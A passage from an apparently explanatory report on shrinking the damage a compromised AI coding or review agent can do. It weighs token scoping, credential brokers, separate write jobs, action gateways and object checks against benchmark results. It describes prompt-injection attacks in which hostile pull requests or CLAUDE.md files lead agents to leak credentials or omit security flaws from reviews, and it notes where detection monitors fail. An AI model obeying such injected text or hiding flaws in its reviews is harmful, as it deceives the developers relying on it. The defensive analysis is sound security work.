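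Some scales give too little weight to reading. The impact score in *Recursive Governance* (2026) runs from 1 to 10 and gives 1 to an agent that only retrieves information. In the invented company, reading accounts for $710,000 of the $810,000 in estimated damage, and false approvals account for the rest. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of malicious skills for agents, reports an average CVSS score of 1.84 for data exposure, compared with 4.16 for command injection. CVSS does not account for what the exposed data are worth to their owner.

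### False precision

The company guessed both of the numbers used to calculate its expected loss of $40,500, so the figure is less precise than it looks. Severity scores can also look more exact than they are. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS and an older OWASP method, and six threats were critical under the OWASP method but none were under CVSS.

The company can give ranges and check whether its decision changes within them. Suppose every loss could be anywhere from half to twice the stated value, and p could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. The expected loss with the wide token would then lie between about $20,000 and $324,000, which is too wide for a budget. But in the case least favourable to the restriction, with the first two losses halved and the other two doubled, the ratio would still be 2.6. The company would therefore have good reason to narrow the token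 even though it could not estimate its expected loss precisely.

Known totals can also serve as a check on an estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that one type of ransomware group causes $102 million in losses a year. It multiplies the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, success rate and loss per attack, and describes this as simple multiplication. The same inputs imply about $20 million in ransom payments, which the paper compares with a worldwide total of $813 million in 2024. This comparison can only rule out absurd estimates, since an estimate that passes may still be wrong.

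### Losses that do not add up

The company may have counted the same loss twice, for example by including customers who leave in both the database line and the private-code line. According to Srivastava, the combined loss from overlapping losses is at least as large as the largest one and no larger than their sum. The loss after a compromise is then between $500,000 and $810,000 for the wide token and between $100,000 and $110,000 for the narrow one, so the ratio between them could be anywhere from 4.5 to 8.1.

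The sum of the separate losses is an upper limit only if no loss makes another worse. Reconnaissance may show an adversary which false approval would cause the most damage, so the combined loss could exceed the sum.

Some losses may not be measurable in the same unit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between exposed customer records, dollars and regulatory breaches, and that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) suggests that data exposure, outages and damage to reputation may need separate budgets. The company could similarly report the number of exposed customer records alongside the estimated financial loss, and would then have to decide openly how to weigh one against the other.

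### Unknown secrets

The estimate leaves out the second live secret, and there may be others that no scanner has found. Srivastava requires the remaining risk to be stated as either an upper bound or an explicit admission that nobody can give one, and "never silently zero". The company should therefore list the unexplored server and mark its loss as unknown.

It can still test how much the omission matters. If the server were worth as much to an adversary as the database, the loss after a compromise would be $1,310,000 with the wide token and still $110,000 with the narrow one. Unknown secrets in the private repositories strengthen the case for the narrow token, which keeps them all out of the agent's reach. An unknown $500,000 secret on the runner would weaken it, because the agent could read that secret with either token. The losses would then be $1,310,000 with the wide token and $610,000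 with the narrow one, a ratio of only 2.1.

Zhang and Jiang list eight kinds of harm an agent can do to its owner, without ranking them. A company can use the list to check its damage estimate for missing items. One kind of harm is the disclosure of commercially sensitive relationships, such as client lists or merger talks. If the private repositories contain such material, an estimate of $200,000 that covers only the code is too low.

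### Ranking the worst cases without money

Some comparisons can be made without estimating what each asset is worth. An adversary with the wide token can reach everything they could reach with the narrow one. As long as additional access never reduces the damage, the wide token's worst case is therefore at least as bad as the narrow token's, whatever the database is worth.

The company cannot use this reasoning to compare options that remove different things, such as taking away the agent's right to approve and replacing the live secrets. It can instead compare the worst outcome still possible under each option. Srivastava recommends a similar stress test, in which an organization considers whether it could withstand a severe but plausible scenario, without assigning the scenario a probability.

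| Option | Worst known outcome that remains | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Theft of the customer database | No |
| Remove the agent's right to approve | Theft of the customer database | No |
| Replace both live secrets | Disclosure of private code | No |
| Limit the token to one repository | Approval of a harmful change | Mostly, if somebody notices before the release |

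Limiting the token ranks first and replacing the secrets ranks second. Their expected losses, $5,500 and $15,500 at a 5 percent chance of compromise, give the same order. The table does not distinguish between the first two options listed because database theft remains possible in both, but removing the right to approve lowers the expected loss from $40,500 to $35,500.

Ranking also needs some judgement about severity. Srivastava sorts agents' actions into four classes, from those with no external effect to those that are irreversible. Reconnaissance would be in the irreversible class along with the database theft, because an adversary cannot unlearn a list of security alerts. But the company would much rather suffer the reconnaissance than the theft, and its staff could agree on that without estimating the financial loss from either.

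## Which changes shrink the blast radius, and what do they cost?

Limiting the token, which takes away read access, was the best single change for the invented company. Operators can also remove live secrets, exit channels or authority over merging:

| What the change removes | Typical change | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read access | A short-lived token for one repository | Context from related projects |
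| Live secrets | A separate program that holds the credentials | Tools that only work if they hold the credential themselves |
| Exit channels | A list of permitted destinations, and a second job that posts a limited set of outputs | Research on unlisted websites, and any output nobody planned for |
| Authority over merging | Reviews that can only comment | Approvals without a person |

Restricting who can start the agent means fewer people can try to compromise it, but it doesn't shrink the blast radius, because an attacker who gets past the restriction can still reach everything the agent can.

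### Narrower tokens

A GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Their example is a coding assistant that uses an older, broader kind of token. It has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one project's open issues takes only two read-only tools in one repository. If the token allowed only that access, a hostile issue could not lead the assistant to the user's private code. But the same token would not work for a later task that needs write access, such as fixing a failing build, or that involves another repository.

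Somebody has to keep adjusting a narrow token, and most people avoid the work. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A code-review agent is easier to restrict than a general assistant because it does much the same job on every run, so its operator can work out the permissions once.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

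A broker is a separate program that holds a credential and makes authenticated requests for the agent. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a proxy outside the agent's container holds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent sends its model requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them.

An adversary who controls the agent can still use the key through the broker, but only for requests the broker accepts and only while they control the agent. They cannot copy the key and use it from their own machine.

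GitHub describes keeping secrets from agents as a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need the compilers and scripts installed on the runner. It therefore shows the agent the runner's files with selected paths blanked out. The agent could still read a secret stored at a path that nobody thought to blank out.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker with 16 probes, and all 16 gave the secure result. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the probes did not find the credential in the sandbox's environment variables, the request the code had prepared, or 12 common file locations. The credential also did not reach three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a destination that an adversary had taken over.

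Kenney and colleagues also scored several dangers on a scale up to 25, using their own judgement. With the broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker does not reduce what a key is allowed to do. One connection failed because the broker put the key in a part of the request that the service did not check. The service refused the request, so nothing leaked, but the agent could not have done its job.

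### One job reads and another writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows divides each run into stages, which GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions and saves the changes it wants to make, such as a comment, in a file.
2. A detection job, which cannot write to the repository either, checks the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the run stops.
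3. Separate jobs carry out the changes, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts comments, for example, cannot change code.

A compromised agent can therefore affect the repository only through what it writes to that file. That content can still do harm, as the permitted comment did in the GitLost test.

By default, the detection job is a second AI agent that runs on the same engine and is told to look for threats, so it may fail on the same attacks as the first. Operators can add conventional scanners.

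The protection also depends on which outputs the operator allows. If an operator lets the agent submit reviews without specifying which kinds, the agent can submit approvals as well as comments. GitHub recommends allowing only comments. Other optional outputs let the agent merge pull requests, after some policy checks, or approve workflow runs that are waiting for permission. A maintainer would normally decide whether to approve those runs.

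GitHub says separating the writes requires one extra job. The firewall prevents the agent from looking up documentation on sites that aren't on the allowlist.

### GitInject's test of countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of several changes by testing each set of defences on nine attacks delivered through pull requests and on five ordinary review tasks. Four of the attacks were designed to steal credentials, four to corrupt the review's verdict, and one to run up the owner's language model bill.

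Six of the nine attacks used the agent's configuration file. Coding agents treat files such as CLAUDE.md as guidance from the project's owner. But a workflow that fetches a contributor's version of the code also fetches their version of this file, so the agent may follow a stranger's text as if its operator had written it.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
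| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not leave the checkout credential on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, such as CLAUDE.md, before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Inexpensive set: all three of these changes | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Start the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full set: the inexpensive set and the restriction to trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
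| Limit the agent to an advisory role | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the checkout credential off the runner takes one setting. It stopped three of the four thefts without breaking any tasks. The fourth theft also targeted a key for Google's Gemini models, which was in the environment of the agent's own program. Restricting the tools stopped all four by removing the shell commands they relied on, but one ordinary task also needed those commands.

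The inexpensive set of three changes did not stop two attacks. One increased the model bill by $0.32 per pull request if the model refused and $1.11 if it complied, so 100 pull requests would cost the owner at most $111. The other used the pull request's description to make the agent leave a security flaw out of its review. None of the three changes affects that attack, because it needs no shell, credential or configuration file. The table counts the two attacks equally, but a hidden flaw in the payment company's refund code could cost far more than $111.

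Starting the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks by itself in this test, partly because they all came from outsiders. The full set of changes stopped no more attacks and failed one more task. The restriction would not stop a hostile configuration file that somebody had already merged, or a pull request from an employee's hijacked account, but the other changes could still limit the damage from those. The restriction also denies outsiders an automatic review, although their code may need one most. GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly ignores pull requests from forks unless the operator allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

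A maintainer can instead decide whether to approve each outsider's run before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval stops every attack but granting it restores the full exposure, so the maintainer has to notice the hostile text before the agent reads it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but people who almost always say yes may well miss a harmful one.

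### Why an advisory role does not restore trust in the review

An agent in an advisory role can comment but cannot merge. All nine attacks still succeeded against it because none of them required merging. The agent still read the outsider's text, still had credentials it could disclose, and still gave the person making the final decision reviews that left out the flaw.

The change shrinks the blast radius because the agent can no longer merge a harmful change without a person. It does not make the review more accurate.

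### Forbidden combinations

Sometimes a task needs every permission the agent has, and the danger comes from using them together, as when an agent must both read confidential documents and send email. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* records what the agent has done in a session and refuses combinations on a forbidden list, such as reading a confidential document and then sending something outside the company. It also compares each action with a task description that the agent cannot change.

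The author tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. Each of the 609 test cases paired a task with an attack, and the attacker's action was inserted after the agent's first legitimate one to imitate a fully compromised model. No attempts to send out data or money succeeded with the gateway, compared with 75 to 100 percent without it, depending on the type of attack and work. The gateway cut the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive actions, and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as adding unwanted calendar events.

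Eighteen attacks still worked. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the task, so the gateway could not distinguish the two. The other four succeeded because the forbidden list did not include reading followed by deleting. The protection depends on how good that list is. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing a single rule raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 percent.

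The cost came from a separate set of 949 pairings, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions:

| Kind of work | No gateway | Strict gateway | Gateway with simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
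| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The loss was much smaller on travel tasks than on banking tasks, and none of the tasks involved writing or reviewing code, so a coding agent's loss could be quite different.

### Checking the object instead of its name

A coding agent may get permission to open a file name that looks harmless but is really a link to a file of passwords. *Names Are Not Objects*, published in October 2026, describes a broker that prevents this. The broker finds the actual file or program behind a name and uses that to decide whether to allow the request. When it carries out the request, it checks that the name still leads to the same object. If a person approves a request, the approval covers only that object and works only once.

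Simpler defences did much worse on the same 74 attacks. A list of permitted tools stopped eight. Adding a sandbox around the agent's commands, similar to those in current products, raised this to 18. The full system blocked 58, held 14 for a person to decide and let through two, both of which sent a disguised secret to a permitted destination. Without the approval step, 18 more attacks would have succeeded, so the system relies heavily on people reading the requests carefully.

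The system completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven complete workflows. Of the three that failed, one had to start other programs and one had to create a Python environment, both of which the system prevents. The third tried to commit an edited file without first staging it (marking it for inclusion), although committing a staged file works. Many build tools start other programs, so these restrictions would affect a coding agent more than a code-review agent. The delay was about four milliseconds for a simple request.

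### Permissions on loan

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme for agents whose needs change from task to task, called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. The loans expire, and while they last they use up a budget that refills over time. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

cost = s × total weight of the borrowed permissions
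s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. A session with one of the three has φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and s = 3. The program that issues permissions always refuses the third.

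Suppose an agent that has read public issues has to fix a failing build. It borrows read access to the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then both read and write access for another six at 14 units a minute, including the surcharge. The total charge is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start. The agent can see these rates in advance, so it has a reason to ask for less, though nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to them.

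In a second example, a hostile issue leads the agent to borrow access to eight private repositories before the budget rules out a ninth. The agent cannot publish any of their code in that session, even after the loans expire, because the session still counts as having had private data. The same rule would stop a developer from moving private code into a public project unless the owner made an exception.

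Both examples come from an illustrative simulation. The budget limits how long an agent holds its permissions, but an agent can copy a repository in seconds. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of five a minute, an agent can spend 900 units in an hour. At the lowest possible rate for access, that is enough to hold read access to 15 extra repositories for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding access whose misuse would be irreversible, or requiring approval for each use.

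### Two changes at the invented company

The invented company could limit the token to the repository under review and let the agent comment but not approve. Limiting the token reduces the loss after a compromise from $810,000 to $110,000. False approvals account for $100,000 of the remaining loss, so also removing the right to approve could reduce it to as little as $10,000. Removing that right would cut the original loss by only 12 percent on its own, but it can cut the loss that remains after limiting the token by up to 91 percent.

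How much it really removes depends on how often the agent's false reassurance still leads a developer to approve a harmful change:

| How often a false all-clear leads a developer to approve | Loss after a compromise | Expected yearly loss at 5% | Expected yearly loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $10,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Half the time | $60,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Always | $110,000 | $5,500 | $22,000 |

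In the last row, the company gains nothing by removing the agent's right to approve.

The second change also costs staff time. If the agent used to approve 400 code changes a year, and a person who earns $80 an hour now spends 15 minutes on each, that time costs $8,000 a year. At a 5 percent chance of compromise, the second change saves at most $5,000, so it does not pay for itself. At 20 percent, it saves up to $20,000 and probably pays for itself.

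The company could get a better result by having a person approve only the changes where a bad approval would do serious harm, and leaving the rest to the agent. If there are only 100 such changes among the 400, this would cost $2,000 a year and keep nearly all of the benefit. At a 5 percent chance of compromise, it would still pay for itself if a false all-clear worked half the time, since it would save about $2,500.

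### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

Some of these restrictions make the agent less useful. With the strict gateway, the agent completed half of the banking tasks, down from about two thirds. Object checking broke three of seven workflows. A review agent that starts only for trusted authors is of little use to an open-source project that gets most of its changes from strangers.

The least disruptive changes take away little of an agent's usefulness. In Isbarov and colleagues' test, keeping the checkout credential off the runner caused no tasks to fail, and the set of less disruptive changes stopped seven of nine attacks but made one of five tasks fail. Five tasks give only a rough measure of usefulness, and an operator needs to know whether their own agent performs the task that failed. A code-review agent that never runs programs can do without a shell, but a coding agent has no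 good way to check its work if it can't start a build.

Human approval can recover some of the lost work. In *Bounded Agents*, a simulated person's approvals recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 percentage points lost, although a real person might also have approved some of the attacks. Operators can often do better by widening one permission for the task that needs it. The payment company could rerun last month's reviews with a single-repository token and no shell, see which fail, and restore only the access those reviews need.
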